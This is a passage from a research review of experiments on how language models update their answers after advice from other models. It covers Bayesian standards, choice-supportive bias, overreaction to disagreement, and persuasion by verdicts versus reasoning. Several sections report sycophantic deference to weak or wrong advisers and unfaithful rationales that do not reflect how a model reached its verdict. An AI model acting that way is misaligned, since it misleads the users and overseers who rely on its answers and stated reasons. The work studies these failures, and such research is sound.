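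Some shared "errors" are grading mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six problems on which four models all gave the same answer and the grader marked it wrong. In two of them, the answer was correct but written in a different format.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the average correlation of 0.38 among 15 models on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. The average was 0.40 within developers and 0.38 across them, so choosing an adviser from another developer would hardly have lowered it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise reports 0.42 between leading judges from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models. Gorbett and colleagues found a lower correlation across model families, 0.26 instead of 0.36, when they read models' judgments of true and false claims from their internal activations. But the share of false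 claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activations. This is because, by their identity, much of the overlap comes from the models' error rates, so a more accurate adviser may help more than a less similar one.

### Whether the reasons make the verdict redundant

Suppose the adviser supports its verdict with a calculation. One could argue that once the receiver has assessed the calculation, it should give the verdict no further weight, because the verdict is only the adviser's conclusion from the calculation and the receiver has now drawn its own.

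The argument guards against counting the same evidence twice. In the two-option question, suppose the receiver reads the reasons and judges that they favor A by 7 to 3. Its confidence in B should fall from 0.75 to 0.5625, as it did for the bare verdict of a 70% adviser. If it then updates again because a 70% adviser concluded A, its confidence in B falls to 0.36 and it switches to A.

But the argument holds only if the adviser based its verdict entirely on the stated reasons and the receiver can assess them as well as the adviser can. One of these conditions often fails.

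An adviser's verdict may reflect information that its stated reasons leave out. The adviser may have read documents that the receiver hasn't seen, or tried several approaches and reported one. The system may also withhold the adviser's chain of thought, as Anthropic's adviser product does. In these cases, the verdict deserves some weight beyond what the stated reasons justify.

A rationale can also be *unfaithful*, which means it doesn't describe what led the model to its verdict. A model might reproduce an answer from its training data and then write a faulty derivation of it. A receiver that finds the fault shouldn't dismiss the verdict entirely. If this adviser's verdicts are right 60% of the time even when its derivations are faulty, the receiver's confidence in B should still fall from 0.75 to 0.67. To test whether stated reasons are complete, researchers could collect rationales that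 careful readers find worthless and check whether the accompanying verdicts are right more often than chance.

Unfaithfulness can also make reasons look better than they are. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) shuffled the answer options on science questions and found that their order accounted for part of GPT-4.1 models' apparent confidence. If a model chose an answer because of its position, its rationale is unlikely to mention that. The model may have picked the answer first and then written an argument for it, as it could have for another option.

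A persuasive argument deserves less weight the more easily the adviser could have written one for a wrong answer. If an adviser produces a convincing case for 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, reading its convincing case for A should lower a receiver's confidence in B only from 0.75 to 0.73. This calculation assumes that the case is the only new evidence and that the receiver has no track record for the adviser's verdicts. A receiver that can verify every step of a proof doesn't have this problem, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on what led the adviser to write it.

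The receiver's ability to assess reasons matters just as much. Suppose it approves 80% of the rationales for right verdicts but also 60% of those for wrong ones, and the adviser is right 70% of the time. Its confidence in B should then be 0.49 if it approves the adviser's rationale for A and 0.72 if it rejects that rationale. In both cases it has to combine its own assessment with the adviser's track record. A receiver that couldn't tell good rationales from bad ones should treat the advice as a bare verdict, which would put its confidence in B at 0.5625. The track record stops mattering only for a receiver that never approves an argument for a wrong answer.

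A weak receiver may therefore be right to follow a strong adviser whose reasoning it can't check. It should do so because the adviser is usually right, and it shouldn't give the advice more weight because the reasoning is long or fluent, unless length or fluency helps distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones.

Even an able receiver may make the same mistakes as the adviser, so its assessment of the adviser's reasons, like its own answer, can be correlated with the adviser's errors. In one problem from *LLMs as a Jury*, all four models calculated an enthalpy of formation, a measure of the energy involved in forming a compound, as 1,900 kilojoules per mole. The expected answer was the same quantity per gram. The error is mild, but a fifth model that also reports enthalpies per mole would find nothing wrong with the calculation.

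A model that receives advice may be able to check an answer it couldn't have produced. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognize the right answer before they could supply it. But when further training replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer and still accepted the old one. A model in this state could approve a rationale for either answer. These tests cover single facts, and a long argument can fail in more ways.

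*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tests rationales more directly, by measuring how often models that produce an example agree with themselves when they evaluate it. Averaged over ten models, agreement was 83% for right answers with right reasons, but 46% for right answers with incomplete reasons. Such low consistency is a bad sign, although it doesn't measure accuracy. A receiver that can't reliably tell whether reasons are complete also can't tell when it can safely disregard the verdict.

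### Advice that the receiver can ignore

Advice should never make an ideal receiver do worse on average. The receiver can still give the answer it would have given without the advice, and it changes that answer only if another is more likely to be right. Gong and colleagues take this principle from value-of-information theory, citing David Blackwell (1953) and Ronald Howard (1966), and use it as the baseline for their handoff experiments. In those experiments, messages sometimes lowered accuracy.

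Advice can be valuable even if the adviser is less accurate than the receiver. Suppose an adviser answers 70% of two-option questions correctly, and its errors are independent of the receiver's. A receiver with 75% confidence in every answer never switches, so it gains nothing. If its confidence is instead 60% on half of the questions and 90% on the rest, it is still right 75% of the time, but it should follow the adviser on the first half and ignore it on the second. This raises its accuracy to 80%, the average of 70% and 90%.

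Gong and colleagues interpret a loss of accuracy as a sign that the receiver can't effectively ignore a wrong message. That is plausible for a language model, because the message is part of the text from which it computes its answer. But a receiver can also lose accuracy because it has a false belief about the adviser. If a prompt describes an adviser as 90% accurate when it is right only 50% of the time, even a perfect Bayesian receiver will follow its advice too often. An ideal receiver can also do worse if researchers select only wrong messages, because the principle that advice doesn't hurt such a receiver applies to the average over all the messages it could expect.

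For the same reason, a single bad outcome doesn't show that an update was a mistake. On 100 questions where the receiver above is 60% sure, it should adopt the adviser's answer every time. Doing so loses 18 of the 60 questions it had right and corrects 28 of the 40 it had wrong. The receiver gains ten correct answers overall, but its harmful revision rate is 30%. A receiver can therefore have a substantial rate of harmful revision even when it uses advice as well as possible.

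In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge an update by the support available when the model made it. Good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and an unsupported claim is sometimes true, so judging the model by the outcome would hold it responsible for information it didn't have. On this view, a model that abandons a wrong answer because of a baseless assertion has given that assertion too much weight, even though the revision counts as beneficial.

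Outcomes over many questions still show whether a receiver weighs advice well, but only if the advice is as reliable as the receiver has reason to think. In their first experiments, Shapira and colleagues attach a claim for a wrong answer to every question, and in some conditions the prompt states how often the claim's source has been right before. Every switch to the claimed answer is then harmful, even if the model reasonably believed the stated accuracy. To test whether a model gives such a source too much weight, an experiment would have to mix right and wrong advice in the stated proportions.

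## Holding to one's own answer and overreacting to contradiction

Researchers can judge how a model responds to advice without knowing whose answer was right, as long as they know how confident the model was beforehand. Kumaran and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, took this approach in July 2025 and found two opposing errors. Models held on to an answer too firmly when they could see it was their own, and they lost too much confidence in it when an adviser disagreed.

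### The two-turn experiment

The main experiment used two-option latitude questions like the one about Ban Pa Sak. Gemma 3 12B answered about three in four correctly. Kumaran and colleagues read its confidence from the rescaled probabilities of the tokens "a" and "b". They then told Gemma in a second prompt what another model had answered and let it change its own answer.

This second prompt had 36 versions. It either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The fictitious adviser agreed with that answer, disagreed with it, or had its own answer replaced with "xx", and it never gave reasons. Its stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in every version.

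Because a model has only its context, researchers can record its first answer and then ask again as if it had never given one. Experiments on people cannot hide the first answer in this way, since people remember what they said.

When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time if the prompt hid its first answer, but only 39.2% of the time if the prompt showed it. Neither rate is wrong in itself, because both average over advisers with very different stated accuracy, and a model should nearly always follow an adviser that is 100% accurate. The versions without advice are easier to interpret. In those, Gemma changed roughly 12% of its answers when its first answer was hidden (a figure implied by the reported averages) and none when it was visible. Across all versions, seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

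This is *choice-supportive bias*, which means becoming more confident in an answer because one sees that one has already given it. Trusting an earlier answer makes less sense for Gemma than for a person who has forgotten their reasons. Gemma gave its first answer without writing any reasoning, and it had the same question and the same training the second time, so it could learn almost nothing from its earlier answer letter that it couldn't work out again.

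### Too large a response to disagreement

Kumaran and colleagues measured the response to advice itself using the versions with the first answer hidden. They divided each change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. The ratio averaged 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.095 for agreeing advice. With the first answer visible, the ratio for opposing advice was still 2.0 after subtracting the boost from seeing that answer.

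In the earlier two-option example, the receiver's confidence in B should fall from 0.75 to 0.5625 when a 70% adviser chooses A. A fall 2.58 times as large would leave it at about 0.27, so the receiver would switch to A. If the adviser had agreed, the receiver's confidence should have risen to 0.875. A rise 1.095 times as large would have taken it only slightly higher, to 0.887.

However, the ratio is an average over many questions and several stated accuracies, and it can't hold in every case. If an adviser with a stated accuracy of 90% disagrees, the same receiver's confidence should fall from 0.75 to 0.25, and even a fall to zero would be only 1.5 times as large. The average reaches 2.58 because the ratio is much higher in other cases, such as when the adviser is barely better than chance and confidence should hardly change.

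Gemma also overreacted to weak advisers. An ideal receiver switches only when the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence, so it stops switching at a confidence of 0.5 for a 50% adviser, 0.6 for a 60% adviser and 0.7 for a 70% adviser. Gemma switched in more than half of cases until its confidence reached 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96 respectively. So when it was 75% sure, it usually deferred to an adviser that the prompt described as no better than chance.

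Kumaran and colleagues describe the drop in switching around these points as cliff-like. It is steeper than a straight line, but by their fitted slopes the switching rate takes between 0.24 and 0.37 of the confidence scale to fall from 90% to 10% of its maximum. An ideal receiver's switching rate would fall far more steeply. The main problem with Gemma's threshold, though, is that it is too high.

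I am less convinced by the contrast between disagreement and agreement. Gemma's prompt described the other model as "trained on exactly the same dataset", which is a reason to expect shared mistakes, but the Bayesian standard treats the two models' errors as independent. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.38, the average Chen measured among models on a different test, the receiver's confidence in the example should fall only to 0.60 when the adviser disagrees and rise only to 0.80 when it agrees. The fall to 0.27 would then be 3.2 times as large as it should be, and the rise to 0.887 would be 2.7 times as large. By that standard, the model overreacts to agreement nearly as much as to contradiction.

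Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. They also argue that sycophancy alone can't explain their results, partly because it should make models overreact to agreement as well as contradiction. If models do overreact to agreement, that reason no longer holds. Choice-supportive bias would still need a separate explanation, since deference alone wouldn't make a model keep its own answer.

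### When the two errors cancel

The table gives each model's average confidence in its first answer minus the confidence that Bayes' rule prescribes. Positive numbers mean too much confidence and negative numbers too little.

| Advice and first answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, answer hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| No advice, answer visible | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
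| Opposing advice, answer hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Opposing advice, answer visible | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

When Gemma 3 27B receives opposing advice and can see its own answer, its average error is only 0.007, because seeing the answer raises its confidence about as much as the contradiction lowers it. Testing only this condition would therefore make the model appear to weigh advice almost perfectly. When its answer is removed from the context, the error grows to −0.338. The scores are also averages of signed errors, so even a score near zero doesn't show that the model was right about individual questions.

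The same model can therefore look stubborn to one developer and easily swayed to another. Gemma 3 12B resists most contradictions when a system keeps its earlier answers in the conversation, but gives way to most when the system removes those answers to save space or starts a fresh conversation for the review step. It also resists more when it is more confident, so a developer who tests it on easy questions will see more resistance than one who tests it on hard ones.

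The two biases don't cancel out in every model. GPT-4o changed 87.9% of its answers after opposing advice when the prompt hid its first answer and 83.8% when the prompt showed it, so its overreaction to contradiction far outweighed its tendency to keep its own answer. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview behaved more like Gemma, changing 81.8% of its answers when the first answer was hidden and 36.2% when it was shown. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model didn't respond sensibly to advice, since it changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed.

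### Why a visible answer sticks

A model could be copying the answer letter it is shown without processing the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even, a task it always gets right on its own, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these planted wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own correct ones, so it must have processed the question again. It may still have done some copying, because it kept about a quarter of the planted answers.

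Another possibility is that anything in the context outweighs what a model has to recall from training. Kumaran and colleagues invented cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were as visible as the earlier answer. The bias remained, with the model changing 17.2% of its answers when they were visible and 33.2% when they were hidden.

The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. The rate of change was 33.2% with that answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model is staying consistent with its own answer rather than anchoring on any answer it sees.

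A later experiment makes that conclusion less secure. Xinyi Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave Qwen3.5-27B questions that it answers correctly only some of the time. When the prompt contained only the question and another participant's wrong verdict, the model lost 27.6% of its initially correct answers. Showing the model its earlier reasoning and answer reduced the effect of the wrong verdict by 22.3 percentage points, and presenting the same text as another participant's solution reduced it by 22.2 points.

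The two findings may be compatible, because Kumaran and colleagues showed only a letter and Ni showed a worked solution. A correct argument can help a model no matter who wrote it, while a letter alone may influence the model only when it is the model's own answer. Ni also tested a verdict without reasoning, attributed to someone else, which would have been the closest comparison, but too many of those runs failed to finish for the result to be usable.

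*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) places a single "Yes" or "No" in the model's previous turn and measures how it shifts the answer to a different question. Most of the effect depends on one direction in the model's activations, and removing that direction leaves at most 17% of the effect in every model tested. Because the experiment concerns consistency between questions, the same mechanism may not explain why a model stands by its answer to a single question.

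### Tests on later models

Kumaran and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, mostly on one simple task in which the adviser gave no reasons. A statistical model they fit to four-option factual questions also predicted Gemma's behavior on school mathematics. This extends the result to other questions, but not to newer models or to advice with reasons.

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) reports the closest test on later models. Its questions take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. The model answers alone, three scripted peers then state the same wrong answer without reasons, and the model answers again. Ni and Zou kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so any switch to the peers' answer is a harmful revision.

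Replacing the model's first answer with "(answer submitted)" raised the share of cases in which it gave in from 8% to 89% for Qwen3.5-4B, from 39% to 73% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 25% to 36% for Gemma-4-E4B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the oldest of the four, the share fell from 90% to 71%. A visible first answer therefore made three of the models less likely to give in, by very different amounts, and made Llama more likely to do so. Llama's prompt format was also different, which may have contributed. The experiment doesn't measure confidence or state how accurate the peers are, so it can't show whether the later models still overreact by Bayesian standards.

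Ni and Zou also examined the models' activations for the unstated middle step, here Spain. When the first answer was hidden, all four models still represented this step while giving the peers' answer. Artificially strengthening that representation restored the original answer in up to 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, but had no effect in the other two models. At least some models that give in evidently still have what they need to answer correctly.

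Models are also less likely to correct a wrong answer when they can see it. In Xinyi Ni's experiment, a model given a note with only the correct answer fixed 80.2% of its wrong answers when its earlier reasoning was hidden, but 23.3% when it was visible. The note doesn't account for the whole gap, because even without one, the model corrected itself less often when it could see its earlier reasoning (8.5% against 21.4%). When the note included an explanation, the model fixed 71.4% even with its earlier reasoning visible. The resistance that Kumaran and colleagues measured with verdicts alone may therefore be much weaker when the adviser gives good reasons.

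Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models on 240 moral questions, with users in place of adviser models. Even without pressure, the models kept an answer already in the conversation more often than they would have given it from scratch. Huang and Zhang planted some answers that the model itself seldom gives, and the models abandoned these only about half as often as they would have given a different answer without having seen them.

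A mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger when a model was uncertain, with its own repeated answers to a question nearly split, than when those answers always agreed. Claude Opus 5, which also makes little use of sources described as reliable, was unaffected at any level of uncertainty.

On arithmetic questions, Huang and Zhang could also tell whether the changes were improvements. Under the same mildly worded opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more readily than right ones, by 51 points, usually after recalculating. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and mostly showed no new work. Counting only changed answers would make both models look easily swayed, even though the pressure led Sonnet to check its work.

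Tests that give models new evidence instead of advice have mixed results on which error is more common. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tracks reasoning models' beliefs as experimental results arrive, and all of them overreact, replacing most of their initial belief at the first step. In *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark in which later information can overturn an earlier conclusion, GPT-5.1 kept its first prediction in 43% of the conversations where the correct answer had changed. On a related type of problem it did so in only 5%, and GPT-5-mini did so in 2% on both types. How often a model keeps its answer in one kind of task is evidently a poor guide to how it will behave in another.

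### Correct help that goes unused

Some models fail even when they have the whole solution. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) gave three reasoning models problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and inserted the correct solution and answer at different points in their chains of thought. The models often kept reasoning, doubted the solution, and sometimes finished with a wrong answer. On one problem, none of them confidently reached the correct answer, though one settled on it nearly 3,000 tokens after the insertion, with the hedge "perhaps given the time I have".

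The models had no way of knowing that the solution came from a reliable source. It appeared as one of their own thoughts, usually after the word "Alternatively", which these models also write before attempts that fail. Doubting such a passage is often sensible, even though the result here looks like extreme underweighting. The models were also small or early by current standards, and Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues report few overall rates, so it is hard to say how common the failure was.

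Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, gave ten open models the opening part of a stronger model's correct reasoning on problems that they had solved at most once in eight attempts. On the mathematics problems that were too hard for all ten, no model solved more than 9.2% with this help. When each model worked on its own set of hard problems, the best reached 35.0%. The models may have given the help enough weight and still failed, because completing a partial derivation takes mathematical skill, whereas adopting a verdict does not.

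In a companion test, the same researchers inserted reasoning about an unrelated problem into models' work on problems they could reliably solve. Across 15 models, average accuracy in mathematics fell from 100% to 74.9%. Models that were better at solving problems on their own were not always better at ignoring the inserted reasoning. AM-Thinking-32B, the strongest of them on the standard mathematics tests, solved only 33.4%, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B solved 98.4%.

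In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After every wrong attempt, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback based on the correct answer, with the answer itself masked. Even the best models ended below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback, by 15% to 25% on AIME problems and by 3% to 8% on difficult science questions.

Jiang and colleagues' multiple-choice results are the clearest evidence that models underuse feedback. The models often returned to the same one or two options after feedback had rejected them, even though avoiding a rejected option takes no special skill. Choice-supportive bias might explain this, since all the earlier attempts stayed in the prompt. However, the researchers found that a model's confidence did not explain its resistance to feedback, so a bias that works by raising confidence may not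 be the cause.

Models do better in more recent results. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares how often models repair flawed responses when they do and don't receive feedback. On artificially damaged responses, feedback raised the success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one. On naturally occurring flaws, the rate rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. The small model gained more from feedback but still failed on nearly half of the natural cases, and it is unclear from the success rates alone whether it ignored the feedback or couldn't act on it.

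## Whether the answer or the reasoning persuades

When a model changes its answer after reading another model's reasoning, it may have been persuaded by the reasoning or just copied the answer. If models copy answers, an answer alone should sway them about as much as an answer with reasons, and they should adopt a wrong answer even when it follows correct steps. If the reasoning persuades them, relevant reasons should make an answer more persuasive, and correct steps should keep them from adopting a wrong answer that follows.

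### Explanations that weakened advice

An early test suggested that explanations make advice less effective. *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?* (Anagnostidis and Bulian, 2024) studied three open models, Llama 2 70B, Mixtral and Falcon 40B, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions ranging from everyday common sense to graduate-level science. A Llama 2 model played the adviser and recommended every option in turn, so on a four-option question three of its four recommendations were wrong. The tested model saw either the recommended option alone or the option with a few sentences of explanation. The researchers took its answer from the probabilities it gave the option letters, so it could not reason in writing first.

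*Influence* here is the share of cases in which the receiver's most probable answer is the one the adviser recommended. A receiver that ignored the adviser would score 0.25 on four-option questions, because the adviser recommends the receiver's preferred option one time in four. When the adviser gave only an answer, Llama 2 scored 0.938 and Mixtral 0.922. Adding an explanation lowered those scores to 0.865 and 0.885, but raised Falcon's from 0.797 to 0.845. In the Llama 2 family, the largest model was the easiest to influence, with scores above 0.9, compared with about 0.7 for the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

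The difference was far larger on school mathematics, where the wrong options were random numbers between 1 and 1,000. Llama 2 followed 98% of recommendations for a wrong number when they came without an explanation, but only 16% when they came with one. Anagnostidis and Bulian take this as evidence that models can recognize bad reasoning. But bad reasoning is easy to recognize here, since no sensible calculation leads to a random number. The explanations may also have contained some correct steps, which would help a model that has to answer without working anything out.

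An explanation could be bad even when the answer was right. One yes-or-no question was whether ethanol takes more energy to make than it produces. The adviser had the correct answer, "False", and a passage stating that corn ethanol returns 1.3 units of energy per unit of fossil fuel. It wrote that the answer is "False" because production takes more energy than the fuel releases, which is a reason to answer "True". A receiver would get this question right by copying the adviser's answer but wrong by following its reasoning.

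Anagnostidis and Bulian also tried to reduce the adviser's influence by prompting. They told the receiver to be critical of outside opinions or to ignore them, made it begin its reply by disregarding them, and showed it five examples in which a receiver answered correctly whatever the adviser recommended. They tested 16 combinations on each model, including the original prompt, and none brought the influence of explained advice below 0.72. Telling Llama 2 to ignore all opinions raised that influence from 0.865 to 0.897, and the five examples alone raised it to 0.959. For both Llama 2 and Mixtral, the best combination was a mild instruction to be critical and a reply that began by disregarding the opinions, which lowered the influence to 0.760 and 0.725 respectively. Fine-tuning a small Llama 2 model to ignore explanations worked, but the resulting model may ignore good explanations too.

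These prompting results also make the original finding look fragile. Across all 48 combinations of model and prompt, advice with an explanation had more influence than a verdict alone in 23, less in 22, and the same amount in three. The average effect of an explanation on these models was therefore close to zero, and whether it increased or decreased the advice's influence depended on the prompt.

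### The wording of a bare verdict

A year later, another experiment found that models were much more likely to adopt another model's answer when they also saw the reasoning behind it. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, answer multiple-choice questions with written reasoning. They then challenged each model with a conflicting answer from another model. On average, the models adopted the new answer in 24.1% of cases when they saw only the answer, in 43.3% when they also saw about half of the other model's reasoning, and in 56.1% when they saw all of it. All eight models adopted the new answer more often as they saw more of the reasoning.

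When the challenge was a different bare verdict, "The answer should be C", the models adopted it in 84.5% of cases. The rate for full reasoning was 28 points lower than this, though 32 points higher than the rate for the other bare verdict. Kim and Khashabi attribute the 84.5% figure to casual assertiveness. The rate for the other verdict may also be artificially low, because its prompt asked the model to "assess the following reasoning" but supplied only an option letter, and a model could fairly treat the missing reasoning as a defect.

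When models saw full reasoning instead of the answer alone, beneficial revisions rose from 31.7% to 66.4% and harmful ones from 16.4% to 45.2%. The models were somewhat more receptive to right answers, but reasoning also made wrong answers much more persuasive.

In another version, a model condensed the disagreement into a short remark about where the two arguments diverged. The remark did not name an option letter, yet 48.6% of the receivers' answers changed to the challenger's. In the published example, however, the remark still included the verdict, that a sarcastic reply is better described as a "horse laugh", which is the text of the recommended option. The result therefore doesn't show that reasons can persuade without a verdict.

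### One wrong answer, four kinds of support

Hao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping a single simulated peer's wrong answer fixed and changing only the support for it. The peer either stated only its answer, asserted that the answer was correct, added generic text that didn't address the problem, or gave a plausible but wrong rationale specific to the question. GPT-5.4 wrote the rationales.

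The generic text is worded like an argument but has no substance. In one example, the peer writes that the chosen option "fits the overall context of the question" and that there is no clear reason to exclude it. A specific rationale makes a claim that the receiver could check. In one, the peer argues that standard GARCH, a statistical model of how market volatility changes over time, captures the tendency of bad news to raise volatility more than good news does. That is false, because standard GARCH treats good and bad news alike, but a reader who only half remembers the model might be convinced.

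The table shows how often each receiver adopted the wrong answer, over 500 cases per cell.

| What the peer supplied | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| An assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A wrong rationale specific to the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

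Every model adopted the peer's wrong answer most often when it came with a specific rationale. Compared with generic text, the specific rationale raised adoption by 8.8 points for GPT-4o (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 15.6), 25.4 for DeepSeek (17.8 to 33.0) and 18.0 for Qwen (11.2 to 25.2). Compared with the plain assertion, generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely, and it made no clear difference to Qwen. DeepSeek may have treated an argument with no content as a sign that the peer had no good reason for its answer.

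Hao and colleagues took the cases from 100 questions on which GPT-4o had switched from a right answer to a wrong one after reading peers' reasoning in their debate experiment, so these rates don't describe ordinary conversations between models. Choosing those questions raises all the GPT-4o rates and probably favors the conditions with reasoning. But it can't easily explain why specific rationales helped even more with DeepSeek and Qwen, since the questions weren't chosen based on how susceptible those models were.

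The prompt also presented the correct answer as the receiver's previous answer, whether or not the receiver had given it. GPT-4o had given that answer in only 253 of the 500 cases. In another 193, it had originally chosen the answer that the peer now recommended, so some of the apparent persuasion could be GPT-4o returning to its own mistake. But in a second run with new peer texts, it chose the wrong option in only 8.2% of cases when it saw the assigned answer and no peer, so most of the adoption seems to come from the peer.

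The second run also confirms that the gain from specific rationales is more reliable than the gain from generic text. GPT-4o adopted 63.6% of bare answers, 65.6% of answers with generic text and 77.8% of answers with specific rationales. Generic text now raised adoption by only 2 points over bare answers, while specific rationales raised it by 12.2 points over generic text.

Length is a more serious problem, because the generic text was about 130 tokens longer than the assertion and the specific rationale about 100 tokens longer still. For GPT-4o, adoption rose with length in the main run, so length could explain the whole pattern there. Length explains DeepSeek's results poorly, because adoption fell by 12 points from the assertion to the generic text, then rose by 25 from the generic text to the specific rationale. DeepSeek must have responded to some other difference between the texts,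 and the most obvious one is that the specific rationale discussed the question.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that reasons can make a stated answer more persuasive. It can't show whether reasons persuade on their own, because the peer stated the wrong answer in every condition.

### Length and repetition

Length can persuade some receivers. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had one model argue for a wrong answer to a question that another model had answered correctly. When the persuader was a reasoning model, sending its chain of thought along with its argument raised the rate of successful persuasion from 46.3% to 65.8%.

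The researchers then replaced the chain of thought with other text of the same length. Meaningless padding produced 62.3% and random tokens 61.6%, so filler accounted for most of the gain. Repeating the conclusion produced 70.9%, more than real reasoning did.

In another substitution, Zhao and colleagues inserted a different model's thinking about the same question, and persuasion instead fell to 32.4%, below the rate with no thinking at all. They attribute this to flawed or contradictory reasoning. A receiver that responded only to length would have become easier to persuade, so the receivers must have responded to something in the content. All of these messages also included the persuader's ordinary argument, so the results show what extra text adds to an argument but can't show how persuasive an answer alone would have been.

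A case study more directly supports the idea that the conclusion is what persuades the model. When Zhao and colleagues kept Qwen2.5-7B from seeing the words that expressed the conclusion but left the reasoning in place, the model was no longer persuaded. They also measured attention, which is how strongly the model draws on each token in its context. In the final layer, a token in the conclusion received about 20 times as much attention as one in the explanation. But this is only one example, and the researchers warn that attention isn't causal evidence. Hiding the conclusion may also have hidden which option the argument supported, which even a model that follows arguments would need to know.

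### Correct steps with a wrong last line

If the reasoning and the final answer disagree, the model reading them has to choose between them. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) created this conflict with worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The steps were correct, but the last line, such as "The answer is 24", gave a wrong number. The solutions came from the benchmark, so this is not quite one model advising another.

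Small models often followed the last line. Qwen 2.5-3B gave the wrong number in 63% of 500 cases, and Mistral-7B did so in 98%. Among newer models, the rate was 73% for Qwen3-8B and 48% for Qwen3-14B. Qwen 2.5-32B followed the wrong line in 1% of cases.

Some of these comparisons mix different versions of the test. On a single version, larger Qwen 2.5 models followed the wrong conclusion much less often, with the rate falling from 59% at 7 billion parameters to 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The wording of the conclusion also mattered a great deal. When the last line was more forceful, the 7-billion model followed it every time, although that figure includes answers that repeated the wrong number with a minus sign.

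The small models were able to use the steps. On 200 problems, Qwen 2.5-3B was right 58% of the time when it saw the steps without a last line, compared with 6% when it saw only the question. But when the same steps ended with a forceful wrong line, it gave the wrong number 87% of the time.

Garcia also varied the steps and the last line independently. The table shows how often two models gave the right answer.

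| Steps | Last line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

The paper concludes that the last line matters far more than the reasoning, because damaging the steps lowers accuracy by at most 5 points when the last line is correct. That comparison understates the role of the steps, because the model can get nearly every answer right by copying the last line. When the last line is wrong, both models still mostly copy it, but correct steps raise accuracy from 2% to 40% for the smaller model and from 5% to 35% for the larger one.

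An answer seems to have much more influence when it comes at the end of a solution, where the model is about to give its own. When Garcia moved the wrong answer from the last line to a "Context" header before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in 2% of cases instead of 59%.

Who wrote the solution matters little. When the last line of a solution was wrong, Qwen 2.5-3B followed it in 69% of cases with its own solutions and 63% with the benchmark's, which is not a significant difference. The tendency also doesn't depend on the training that turns a model into an assistant, since a version of Qwen 2.5-7B without that training followed the wrong line 90% of the time.

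The receivers apparently did little work of their own before answering. Qwen 2.5-7B got 5% right from the question alone in this experiment, but 49% in another of Garcia's tests, where it wrote out a full solution. This experiment therefore shows how a model reads a finished solution when it has no answer of its own to compare it with. A receiver that recalculates might notice the conflict more often.

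### Fallacies from people and from models

The experiments so far mostly use reasoning that models wrote or text that researchers altered. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) compared fallacies they wrote themselves with mistakes that models made on their own. They used 20 probability puzzles with misleading intuitive answers and tested models from eight developers, each with and without explicit reasoning. Average accuracy was 59% when the prompt contained no suggestion.

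The researchers then added a wrong suggestion in the voice of the user. A bare wrong answer, chosen to match a typical human mistake, lowered accuracy by an average of 11% relative to each model's original score. The same answer with a fallacious argument written by the researchers lowered it by 7%. The third version used a wrong answer that a model had given to the puzzle, along with that model's justification. The researchers chose the model with the best overall score among those that got that puzzle wrong. This version lowered accuracy by 34%, from 59% to roughly 39%.

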